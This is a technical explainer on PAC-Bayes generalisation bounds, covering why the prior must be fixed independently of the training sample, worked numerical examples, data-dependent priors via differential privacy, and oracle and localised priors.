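# Choosing the prior in PAC-Bayes bounds before the training data are seen

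## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and what does the prior do in it?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on the number of training examples and on how far learning has moved from the prior, a probability distribution over models that is fixed before anyone looks at the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the conclusion holds with high probability and up to a small margin. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) traces the term to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" is there because the theory borrows the words "prior" and "posterior" from Bayesian statistics, though it uses them more loosely.

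The theory dates from the late 1990s. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published "A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator" in 1997, and McAllester (1998) proved the first of what are now called PAC-Bayes bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) explains that a learner should be able to build in prior knowledge, as a Bayesian does, and still have a guarantee that holds whatever process generates the data.

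### Training error and true error

Suppose a learner has a training sample of n labelled examples, say photographs with the name of the animal in each. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. A model h is a rule that turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function gives each prediction a score between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

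Each model h has two error rates. The training error r(h) is its average loss on the sample, and the true error R(h) is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. We can compute only the training error, because the distribution is unknown.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single model h that someone picked before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, R(h) is at most r(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. Here δ is the failure probability the user accepts, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The probability is over the draw of the sample. If a hundred laboratories each drew their own 10,000 examples and applied the inequality with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about five to get a false bound.

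Learning breaks the condition because the learner picks the model after seeing the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

### The bound

PAC-Bayes theory deals with selection by letting the learner choose a distribution over models instead of a single one. This distribution, Q, is the posterior. To make a prediction, one draws a model at random from Q and uses it, with a fresh draw for each new input. The average true error of such draws is the Gibbs risk R(Q), and r(Q) is the same average for the training error. Let P be the prior, a distribution over the same models that does not depend on the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,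 for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

This version is from Seldin's textbook, and McAllester's original has slightly larger constants. The next section gives the proof and shows where it uses the independence of P.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every posterior Q at once. The learner can therefore try thousands of posteriors, or run an optimiser on the right-hand side of the bound, and the guarantee still holds for whichever one it keeps. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) adds that all the data can be used to choose Q, with none held back for testing.

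Someone who wants to deploy one model, rather than draw a new one each time, can use a variant of the bound that Catoni (2007) proved in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* for a single draw from Q. This variant replaces the KL term with the logarithm of Q(h)/P(h) for the drawn model h, and its confidence level accounts for the randomness of both the draw and the sample.

### The KL term

KL(Q||P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, with densities in place of probabilities for continuous families of models. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution.

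A learner who ignores the data and keeps Q = P therefore has a KL term of zero. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 0.020, not far from the 0.012 for a single fixed model. Any departure from P increases the margin. Seldin interprets the KL term as the amount of selection the learner has done using the sample, and contrasts this with older bounds of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis type, where the penalty depends on the whole class of models and is the same however little the learner selects.

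For a finite or countable class, the KL term equals the average of ln(1/P(h)) under Q minus the entropy of Q, which measures how widely Q spreads its probability. If many models have the same training error and the same probability under P, spreading Q evenly over them gives a smaller bound than picking one.

The KL term is infinite if Q gives any positive probability, even one in a million, to a set of models to which P gives none. The theorem is then still true but gives no guarantee. P can cover models that Q ignores without making the KL term infinite. The prior therefore determines in advance which models can have a guarantee.

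When a model has real-valued parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, a prior with a smooth density gives probability zero to each individual setting of them, so the KL term is infinite if Q puts all its probability on one trained network. Bounds with such priors therefore apply to a distribution over weight settings, usually around the trained one, and not to the trained network itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that an invertible change of variables leaves the KL term unchanged if it is applied to both prior and posterior, so the choice of units for the weights doesn't matter.

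### One model out of finitely many

When the class of models is finite or countable, Q can put all its probability on one model h. The KL term is then ln(1/P(h)), which is finite whenever P(h) is positive. This was the setting of McAllester's simplest result in 1998, and it shows the effect of P most directly, since the higher P(h) is, the smaller the margin for h. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising them for some models means lowering them for others, which then have larger margins.

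If P gives each of M models probability 1/M, the KL term is ln M whichever single model is chosen, and the margin becomes √((ln M + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model and adding up the failure probabilities gives the classical bound for a finite class, whose margin is √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). The PAC-Bayes margin differs only by an extra ln(2√n) in the numerator under the root.

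For a concrete case, let M be 2^100, so that it takes 100 bits to name a model. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05:

- ln M = 100 × 0.693 = 69.3
- ln(2√n/δ) = ln(200/0.05) = 8.3
- margin = √(77.6/20,000) ≈ 0.062

So if the learner picks any one of these 2^100 models and finds a training error of 10%, the true error is at most 16.2% at 95% confidence, a margin of 0.062. The classical bound gives a margin of 0.060. If the learner instead found 2^40 models with the same training error and spread Q evenly over them, the KL term would drop to 60 ln 2 = 41.6 and the PAC-Bayes margin to 0.050. McAllester (2003) pointed out in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that the KL bound beats the single-model bound, even for countable classes, when the posterior covers exponentially many models with similar training errors.

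The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so it can be small even with 2^100 models. For neural networks, it can still be too large. Alquier considers a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. Under a uniform prior the margin is about 5.9. (The tutorial prints 13.58, but its own formula gives the smaller figure.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what we know without data. With a hundred times as many images, the margin would be 0.59, still above the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss between two classes.

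### Two other forms

The square-root form is easy to read, but it is a weakened version of a sharper one, which goes back to Langford and Seeger. For two error rates q and p, define the binary divergence

kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those chances of heads. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

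*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) replaced the ln(2n) term of earlier versions with the smaller ln(2√n) for samples of at least eight. The square-root form follows from the inequality 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q||p). The sharper form limits the true error to the largest p that satisfies it. This p has no closed formula, but a computer can find it quickly by root-finding, as in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015).

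The gain is greatest when the training error is small. If one of the 2^100 models has zero training error, the limit on its true error falls from 6.2% to 0.8%, because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so this is the form to use for a certificate, which is the numerical value of a bound for one trained model.

Catoni's form is linear in the KL term. In its simplest version, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

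R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

Here λ is a positive number that the user must fix before seeing the sample. A large λ makes the KL term small and the middle term large. For one of the 2^100 models, the best value is about 2,400, which gives a margin of 0.060, while a value of 10,000 gives 0.132. In general the best λ depends on Q, and hence on the data. The usual remedy is to choose a finite list of values in advance and replace 1/δ by the length of the list divided by δ. The learner may then use whichever value turns out best. Catoni's monograph has a tighter version, also linear, that drops the term λ/(8n) and multiplies everything else by (λ/n)/(1 − e^(−λ/n)), a factor close to 1 when λ is much smaller than n.

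| Form | Limit on true error, training error 0% | Limit on true error, training error 10% | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 6.2% | 16.2% | Seeing how the terms trade off |
| Binary KL | 0.8% | 14.1% | Numerical certificates |
| Catoni, simplest version, λ = 2,400 | 6.0% | 16.0% | Theory and the design of learning rules |

*One model, uniform prior over 2^100 models, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05.*

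The third form appeals to theorists because it is linear. For a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the right-hand side can be written explicitly. It is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior probability of each model by e^(−λr(h)) and rescales the results to sum to one. For this posterior, *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) uses the identity λr(Q) + KL(Q||P) = −ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(−λr(h)) under the prior. The certificate then depends on the data only through Z. Linearity also makes it easy to average the bound over all possible samples, which is why *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) uses this form to search for the best prior.

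### A prior that nobody has to believe

In Bayesian statistics, a prior usually expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule then determines the posterior. If the prior is badly wrong, the conclusions may be wrong too. McAllester's 2003 paper cites experiments in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when their assumptions failed.

A PAC-Bayes prior carries no such assumption. The theorem holds for every P and every data distribution, so a poor prior can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Two people can each fix a different P before seeing the sample, apply the theorem to the same sample, and each get a valid bound at the stated confidence, though one bound may be 5% and the other vacuous. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, call the prior an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or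 may not use. An engineer can train a network without a prior and use P only to calculate the bound.

The posterior Q in a PAC-Bayes bound can also be any distribution. Bayes' rule would weight each model by the probability it gives to the observed data, regardless of which loss the user cares about. The Bayesian posterior is one permitted choice of Q, so the bound applies to Bayesian methods too, but Seldin notes that a different Q typically gives the smallest bound.

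McAllester advises giving high prior probability to the models one expects to fit well, since a good guess makes the KL term small. The theorem holds wherever the guess came from, as long as it did not come from the sample on which the learner computes r(Q).

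## Why must the prior be fixed without the training data?

The prior must be fixed without the training data because one step in the proof of the bound swaps the order of two averages, which requires a prior that doesn't depend on the sample. The rest of the proof works for any prior, even one built from the training sample.

### The proof

Seldin proves the binary KL form as follows. E_S is the average over samples of n examples drawn from the data distribution, and E_P and E_Q are averages over models drawn from P and Q. For a model h and a sample S, let f(h,S) = n·kl(r(h)||R(h)), which is zero when the training error of h equals its true error and grows as the two move apart.

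The proof starts with an inequality known as the change of measure. For any two distributions P and Q over models,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[e^f].

The average of e^{f(h)} under P equals the average of e^{f(h)}P(h)/Q(h) under Q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is E_Q[f] − KL(Q||P). This inequality holds for each sample separately and for any P, even one chosen using that sample.

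The right-hand side contains one quantity, Z(S) = E_P[e^f(h,S)], that depends on the sample but not on Q. Since Z(S) is non-negative, by Markov's inequality it is at most E_S[Z(S)]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner's choice of Q does not affect Z(S), so this bound holds for every posterior at once.

It remains to find E_S[Z(S)], which is an average over samples of an average over models. The proof reverses the order:

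E_S E_P[e^f(h,S)] = E_P E_S[e^f(h,S)].

Swapping the average over samples S with the average over models drawn from the prior P requires P to be independent of S. If P is the same for every sample, the averages can be taken in either order, just as adding up a table by rows or by columns gives the same total. If P changes with S, each sample puts different weights on the models, so there is no single P to move outside the average over samples. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) quotes the result of the earlier steps with the averages in their original order and uses independence only afterwards, to swap them.

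After the swap, the inner average is taken over samples with the model h held fixed. Maurer proved that this average is at most 2√n when n is at least eight, whatever the true error of h. Misleading samples make e^f very large, but for a fixed model they are correspondingly rare. For example, a model with a true error of 50% makes no mistakes on n examples with probability 2^(−n). When that happens, e^f equals 2^n, so this event adds exactly 1 to the average.

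Together, these steps show that E_Q[f] is at most KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The binary divergence is convex, so kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) is at most the average of kl(r(h)||R(h)) under Q. Dividing by n gives the bound. Alquier proves Catoni's form in the same way, using the same exchange, but with f = λ(R(h) − r(h)) and an inequality of Hoeffding's in place of Maurer's.

### A learner that memorises coin flips

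Suppose each input is a random real number, so no value ever comes up twice, and a fair coin decides each label. Every model then has a true error of 50%. The learner stores its 10,000 training examples in a table. It returns the stored label for any input in the table and "heads" for any other input, so its training error is zero.

Someone who chooses the prior after training can put all its probability on the table that the learner has just built. The posterior is the same point mass, so the KL term is zero. With δ = 0.05, the square-root form then bounds the true error at 2.0% and the binary KL form bounds it at 0.08%, but the true error is 50%. A 95% confidence level permits the bounds to fail on one sample in twenty, and here they fail on every sample.

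The mistake enters the proof where the bound uses 2√n = 200 for the average of Z(S) over samples. The binary divergence between 0 and 1/2 is ln 2, so Z(S) = 2^10,000 for every sample, and the average is the same. The figure of 200 would be right for any one table written down in advance, since such a table would match 10,000 new coin flips with probability 2^(−10,000). But the learner copied its table from the sample, so the table always matches.

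For a finite or countable class of models, Seldin explains the condition another way, treating δ as a budget of permitted failure and P(h) as the share that goes to model h. Someone who assigns the shares after seeing the sample can give the whole budget to whichever model happened to look good on it, and the failure probabilities then no longer add up to δ.

### What independence allows and forbids

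The training sample must not influence the prior, but the prior can be chosen after the sample exists. It is invalid if the person choosing it had studied the same examples, even if they chose it years before training.

An engineer can therefore choose the prior using any information that doesn't come from the training data. This includes the network's architecture and its random initial weights, which are generated independently of the data. Many bounds for neural networks centre the prior on those weights for this reason. Other datasets are allowed too, though a model pretrained on much of the web may have been trained on the sample itself. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out that P only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the training error r(Q), so an engineer can also train P on part of the data and compute r(Q) on the rest.

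The prior may even depend on the true data distribution, which is the same for every sample that could be drawn. Such a prior usually can't be computed, but its KL term may still have a known upper bound. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) describes a case that Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor worked out in 2013. The posterior is the Gibbs posterior, with λ written as τ (a larger τ favours a low training error more strongly). The prior has the same formula, with the true error R(h) in place of the training error r(h). The two distributions are similar enough that, with high probability, the KL term is at most τ√(2/n)·ln(2√n/δ) + τ²/(2n), which contains only known quantities. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = 1,000, this bound is 167 nats.

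The theorem as stated requires a prior that does not depend on any part of the sample, including the inputs, so it excludes even a prior tuned on the training photographs without their captions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model to score well under a reward model trained on people's judgements. The bound for this setting in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) requires a prior that is independent of two sources of randomness, the prompts used for evaluation and the responses that the model generated to them.

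The most likely violation in practice is unreported tuning of the prior. Suppose a team tries 200 settings of a prior on a public benchmark, keeps the one with the smallest bound, and reports that bound as if it had tried no others. The stated confidence is then wrong. Test sets have the same problem. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that once someone alters an algorithm because of test results, the altered algorithm, strictly speaking, needs a new, independent test set.

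The training data can also influence the prior indirectly. If an engineer picks an architecture because others reported good results with it on a benchmark, and then computes a bound on the same benchmark, the prior depends on the sample through those published results. It's hard to say how much harm this does. The effect is probably tiny compared with the memoriser's, but the theorem no longer covers the result, and there is rarely a record from which to calculate a correction.

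### Choosing among several priors afterwards

If the candidate priors P_1, …, P_K are listed before anyone sees the sample, a union bound lets us choose among them afterwards. We apply the theorem to each prior with failure probability δ/K. All K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so we can report the smallest. This adds only ln K to the ln(2√n/δ) term in the formula.

For K = 1,000, the extra term is 6.9 nats. In the earlier example of one model out of 2^100, with 10,000 examples, this raises the margin in the square-root form from 6.2 to 6.5 percentage points. For a million candidates, the term is 13.8 nats and the margin is 6.8 points.

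The shares need not be equal. If prior P_j gets a share w_j of δ, choosing it adds a penalty of ln(1/w_j) nats, so an engineer can reduce the penalty for the most promising candidates by giving them larger shares. The list can be infinite, provided that the shares add up to no more than one. Seldin recommends w_j = 1/(j(j+1)) when there is no reason to favour particular entries, because these shares shrink almost as slowly as they can while still meeting that condition. The thousandth prior then has a penalty of 13.8 nats, twice what it would have on a list of 1,000 priors with equal shares.

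The same result follows from mixing the candidates into a single prior, P = w_1P_1 + … + w_KP_K. Since P gives every set of models at least w_j times the probability that P_j gives it, KL(Q||P) is at most KL(Q||P_j) + ln(1/w_j) for every j. The mixture's bound is never looser than the union bound, and it can be tighter when several candidates put probability near Q. Alquier uses a mixture to choose among several families of models, each with its own prior.

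This accounting gives a valid but useless bound for a learner that memorises its sample. Seldin imagines a learner that predicts from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an odd or an even day of the month. There are 2n students, the learner sees n random draws from them, and it may use any table from identity numbers to "odd" or "even". A table that fits the sample perfectly has a true error of at least 25%, because it can only guess for the students it has not seen. With n = 10,000 there are 2^20,000 possible tables, and each defines a point-mass prior. Choosing among these priors after seeing the sample adds 20,000 × ln 2 = 13,863 nats to the complexity term. The binary KL form then gives an upper bound of 75% on the true error, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing.

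K must count every prior the engineer might have chosen, including those that a different sample would have led to. This matters when the search is adaptive. If the engineer adjusts a prior 50 times, each time based on whether the last adjustment improved the bound, they try only about 50 priors. But the 50 yes-or-no answers could have led to any of 2^50 final priors, so the correction is 34.7 nats instead of 3.9. That is still tolerable with 10,000 examples. If the search had no plan, the correction can't be applied, because nobody can list the priors it might have reached.

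### Priors that depend only slightly on any one example

The penalty in a union bound grows with the number of candidate priors. Dziugaite and Roy instead use a penalty that depends on how strongly the chosen prior reacts to individual examples, which they measure with differential privacy. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example in its input changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. A hospital might use such a procedure to publish statistics without revealing whether a particular patient is in the records. A private procedure can pick up broad features of the data but can memorise little about any particular example.

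Let such a procedure choose the prior P_S from the full sample S. Dziugaite and Roy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P_S) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

The proof uses an earlier theorem of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues to compare the actual pair of sample and prior with an imaginary pair, in which the prior comes from a second, independent sample. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem applies to the imaginary pair, so its bound rarely fails there. Privacy ensures that the probability of any event in the actual pair is at most e^k times its probability in the imaginary pair, plus δ/2, where k = nε²/2 + ε√(n·ln(4/δ)/2). It is therefore enough to apply the ordinary theorem with failure probability δ/(2e^k) instead of δ, which adds k + ln 2 nats to the bound.

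With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, k is 2 nats for ε = 0.01, 65 nats for ε = 0.1, and about 5,150 nats for ε = 1. The middle value is about the number of nats needed to name one model out of 2^100. The last is too large for a useful bound, although ε = 1 counts as fairly strong protection in many privacy applications. Dziugaite and Roy say that the best value of ε is often much less than one and can be hard to achieve.

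One way to get a differentially private prior is to draw a single setting of the network's weights, with probability proportional to a base measure times e^(−τ·loss), where the loss is the average training loss, and centre a Gaussian prior on the result. If the loss on each example lies in an interval of length Δ, replacing one example changes the average by at most Δ/n. The exponential and the normalising constant therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(τΔ/n), so the draw is differentially private with ε = 2τΔ/n. A larger τ favours weights with lower training loss, but it also increases ε and therefore the penalty in the bound.

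Nobody knows how to sample exactly from such a distribution for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added random noise that approaches the desired distribution if it runs long enough. They prove that a centre close to a truly private one still gives a valid bound, with an extra term for the distance. That distance depends on how far the algorithm has converged, which they could not measure. They saw no violated bounds in their experiments, but acknowledge that this could mean either that the algorithm had converged well enough or that the bounds were too loose to reveal a violation.

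An experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, used τ = 1,000 to choose the prior's centre, then larger values of τ to train the posterior. The table compares the resulting bound with Lever and colleagues' bound.

| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
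| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

*Results from Dziugaite and Roy. At τ = 300,000 both bounds are 100%.*

The private prior does better in every row, but its bound loosens as the network improves. Dziugaite and Roy attribute the rival bound's early failure to its limit on the KL term, which is the same for every data distribution, including one with random labels. When they trained on randomly labelled digits, the network began to memorise them once τ exceeded the number of training examples. A bound that depends only on τ must therefore be loose beyond that point, even for a network that has learned correctly labelled digits. The private-prior bound keeps the actual KL term, which can be smaller when the data are easy.

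### A theorem without a fixed prior

The change of measure and Markov's inequality never needed independence, and Rivasplata and colleagues build a general theorem from them alone. Their prior P_S may depend on the sample in any way. They define the exponential moment

ξ = E_S E_(h∼P_S)[e^f(h,S)],

where f can be any function of the model and the sample for which ξ is finite. For any learning rule, fixed in advance, that turns a sample S into a posterior Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

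E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q||P_S) + ln(ξ/δ).

The theorem does not require bounded losses or independent examples either. According to Rivasplata and colleagues, the usual assumptions serve only to bound ξ. If the prior is fixed, we can exchange the averages and bound ξ with Maurer's inequality or a similar one. Each data-dependent prior needs its own argument for bounding ξ, and without one the theorem gives no numerical bound.

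The theorem still gives a valid bound for the coin-flip memoriser. The KL term is zero, but ξ is 2^10,000, so kl(0||R(Q)) is at most ln 2 + ln(20)/10,000, and the upper bound on the true error is 50.02%. The ξ term accounts for the prior's dependence on the training data, which the invalid calculation ignored.

Their main example of a prior for which they can control ξ is a Gibbs prior. It has the form of the Gibbs posterior, with a fixed base measure in place of P and a parameter γ in place of λ, and it uses the whole sample. Someone must fix γ in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

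R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (1/√n)·(KL(Q||P_S) + 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ)).

The proof compares the Gibbs prior with the one obtained by replacing a single example. The two are close when γ is small compared with n, so the prior cannot have adapted much to any particular example. Rivasplata and colleagues also use a second approach. They note that the Gibbs prior changes by a factor of at most e^(2γ/n) when one example changes, and then apply the method of Dziugaite and Roy. The table gives the resulting margins when Q is the Gibbs prior, which makes the KL term zero.

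| γ | Margin, direct bound | Margin, privacy route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 11% |
| 10,000 | over 100% | over 100% |

*n = 10,000, δ = 0.05. The second column uses the square-root form.*

The direct bound improves on the other bound in theory because it has no ln n term, but it is much looser at this sample size. It also divides the KL term by √n without taking a square root, so a posterior only 100 nats from the prior has a margin above 100%.

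Rivasplata and colleagues also study linear regression with the unbounded squared loss. They calculate the exponential moment exactly for a Gaussian prior whose width may depend on the data. The result depends on the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix of the inputs, which are unknown in practice, so the bound helps with analysis but does not give a certificate.

For the Gibbs prior, both margins become vacuous by the time γ reaches n. In the experiment with randomly labelled digits, a network trained in this way started to memorise the labels at about the same value of γ. A prior that depends on the whole sample therefore gives a useful bound only while it is too spread out to memorise the labels. The margins are just as large when the labels are real and a more concentrated distribution would have generalised well, as it did on the correctly labelled digits.

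## Which prior gives the smallest bound?

A prior gives the smallest bound when it puts high probability on the models the learner will pick. Nobody knows in advance which models those are, so choosing a prior means dividing a fixed amount of probability among the candidates.

### A fixed budget

The probabilities in a prior sum to one, so at most 2^k models can each have probability 2^(−k). The table continues the earlier example with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

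| Prior probability of the chosen model | Models that can have this much | Margin, square-root form | Limit on true error if training error is zero, binary KL form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 1,024 | 0.028 | 0.15% |
| 2^(−100) | about 10^30 | 0.062 | 0.8% |
| 2^(−1,000) | about 10^301 | 0.187 | 6.8% |
| 2^(−10,000) | about 10^3,010 | 0.589 | 50% |

In the last row, specifying the model takes as many bits as there are training examples. Even with zero training error, the bound then guarantees no better accuracy than random guessing between two classes.

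The same calculation applies to sets of models, which matters for continuous families, where no single model has positive probability. If Q is the prior restricted to a set A and rescaled, the KL term is ln(1/P(A)), the smallest value possible for any posterior that puts all its probability on A. A region of weight space with prior probability 2^(−100) therefore gives the same margin of 0.062 as a single model with that probability.

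No prior gives the smallest bound for every model. Compared with a uniform prior over M models, any other prior has a larger KL term for at least one model and a larger unweighted average KL term over all M. A non-uniform prior helps on average only if the learner tends to pick the models the prior favours.

Someone with two candidate priors can mix them instead of choosing one. By the mixture argument in the previous section, the KL term for an equal mixture is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above that of the better prior. Suppose one prior gives the chosen model probability 2^(−10) and the other gives it 2^(−1,000). Using the right prior alone gives a margin of 0.0276, using the wrong one gives 0.187, and the mixture gives at most 0.0282. Mixing a bold guess with a flat prior gives the same protection if the guess is wrong. But the possible increase in the KL term grows with the number of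 priors, and an equal mixture of 2^100 priors, each concentrated on a different model, is the uniform prior again.

### Models with no probability

Mixing priors doesn't help with a model that every prior in the mixture leaves out. The Gibbs posterior minimises training error plus a KL penalty. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) prove in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* that this posterior gives a set of models zero probability exactly when the prior does, whatever the data. If an engineer's prior covers only positive values of some coefficient and the true value is negative, no amount of data will correct the mistake.

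As λ grows, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the models with the lowest training error among those the prior covers. Perlaza and colleagues show that these include the best-fitting models in the whole class only if the prior is what they call coherent. A prior is coherent if, for every error level above the lowest achievable one, it gives positive probability to the set of models at or below that level.

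Their learning rule also allows a reference measure with infinite total mass, such as equal weight on each of infinitely many models. The Gibbs posterior can still exist, but the usual PAC-Bayes proof fails because it integrates e^f over the prior. Since e^f is at least 1, that integral is infinite.

Reversing the divergence can avoid the exclusion, because KL(P||Q) stays finite when Q covers models that P leaves out. Suppose the prior puts all its probability on one model that is always wrong, a model outside the prior is always right, and the penalty has weight 0.5. Staying with the prior gives a total of 1 for the error plus the weighted penalty, while moving half of the probability to the good model gives 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.85. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization*, conclude that the best posterior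 covers only the prior's models, whatever the data. That is too strong as a general statement, though it holds when the penalty is heavy enough. For the standard bounds, which use KL(Q||P), the exclusion has no exceptions.

### The best prior for one algorithm

Suppose the learning algorithm is fixed, so each sample S determines a posterior Q_S. Catoni's form is linear in the KL term, so the prior that minimizes the average bound over samples is the one that minimizes the average KL term.

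Let P* be the average posterior, which gives each model its average probability under Q_S over all the samples that could have been drawn. For any prior P, ln(Q_S/P) = ln(Q_S/P*) + ln(P*/P). Now average both sides over models drawn from Q_S and then over samples. Drawing a sample and then a model from its posterior is the same as drawing a model from P*, so the result is

E_S KL(Q_S||P) = E_S KL(Q_S||P*) + KL(P*||P).

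Only the last term depends on P, and it is zero when P equals the average posterior P*. P* is therefore the best prior for this algorithm, and *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* calls it the oracle prior. The paper credits the idea to John Langford and Avrim Blum, who in 2003 worked out the case in which some model makes no errors. It also studies oracle priors conditioned on part of the sample. In the square-root and binary KL forms, the oracle prior minimises an upper limit on the average bound but may not minimise the average bound itself.

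The term E_S KL(Q_S||P*) is the mutual information between the sample and the chosen model, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for a learner that ignores the data. A learner might choose from 2^100 models but, over all possible samples, pick only 1,000 of them, each equally often. A uniform prior then gives a KL term of 69.3 nats and the oracle prior gives 6.9, which reduces the margin from 0.062 to 0.028. Even the oracle prior gives no useful bound for the coin-flip memoriser, because it builds a different table from every sample. The average posterior therefore gives each table probability zero, and the KL term is infinite.

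The oracle prior P* depends only on the data distribution, so it is valid. But as Catoni notes, we usually know it no better than we know that distribution. Using a flat prior P instead increases the expected KL term in the bound by KL(P*||P).

Catoni also describes a prior for someone who knows how the inputs are distributed but nothing about the labels. It needs a distance between models that limits how far their true errors can differ, such as the share of inputs on which they disagree. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, take the shortest list of models such that every model in the class is within distance 2^(−k) of some entry. The prior gives the k-th list a total weight of 1/(k(k+1)), divided equally among its entries.

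For example, suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and each model answers "yes" above some threshold. A list of 512 evenly spaced thresholds has an entry within 2^(−10) of any threshold between 0 and 1. Each entry has prior probability 1/(110 × 512), which makes the KL term 10.9 nats. However the labels arise, the list contains a model whose true error is within 0.1 percentage points of the best, and with 10,000 examples the bound's margin for that model is 0.031. This doesn't carry over to large networks, because the lists grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

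### Localised priors

Catoni approximates the oracle prior for a Gibbs posterior by the same kind of prior that Lever and colleagues used, a Gibbs formula with the true error in place of the training error. P_β denotes this prior with a flat base distribution and β in place of λ. Statisticians call it a localised prior because it favours models with low true error. As before, the bound needs only an upper limit on KL(Q||P_β).

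To find one, Catoni compares P_β with Q_β, the Gibbs posterior with the same base and the same β. For any posterior Q, on average over samples,

E KL(Q||P_β) ≤ E KL(Q||Q_β) + β·E[R(Q) − r(Q)].

The exact identity also contains the logarithms of the two normalising constants, but by Jensen's inequality their difference is never positive on average, so we can drop it. The term KL(Q||Q_β) involves only known quantities. The remaining term is β times the gap between true and training error, which is what the bound is meant to limit. Putting this inequality into a PAC-Bayes bound therefore leaves R(Q) on both sides, and we can solve for it. If the learner uses Q_β itself as its posterior, the KL term vanishes, and for β below n/2

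E R(Q_β) ≤ E r(Q_β) / (1 − 2β/n).

With n = 10,000 and β = 1,000, the training error is multiplied by 1.25, so an average training error of 10% gives an average true error of at most 12.5%. Catoni also proves a version that holds with high probability for a β chosen in advance. If this posterior has a training error of 10%, its true error is then at most 13.9% at 95% confidence.

Neither formula contains the number of parameters or the distance from the base distribution, but the base still affects the bound through r(Q_β). Suppose the base gives probability e^(−5,000) to models that fit perfectly, and nearly all the rest to models with a training error of 50%. With β = 1,000, the formula multiplies the probability of the bad models by e^(−500), which leaves them still far more probable than the good ones. The training error therefore stays at 50%, and the bound is vacuous.

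A related argument gives a bound of the form that Lever and colleagues proved. Let Q be the Gibbs posterior Q_τ and P the localised prior P_τ. The normalising constants cancel when we add the two divergences:

KL(Q||P) + KL(P||Q) = τ[(R(Q) − r(Q)) + (r(P) − R(P))].

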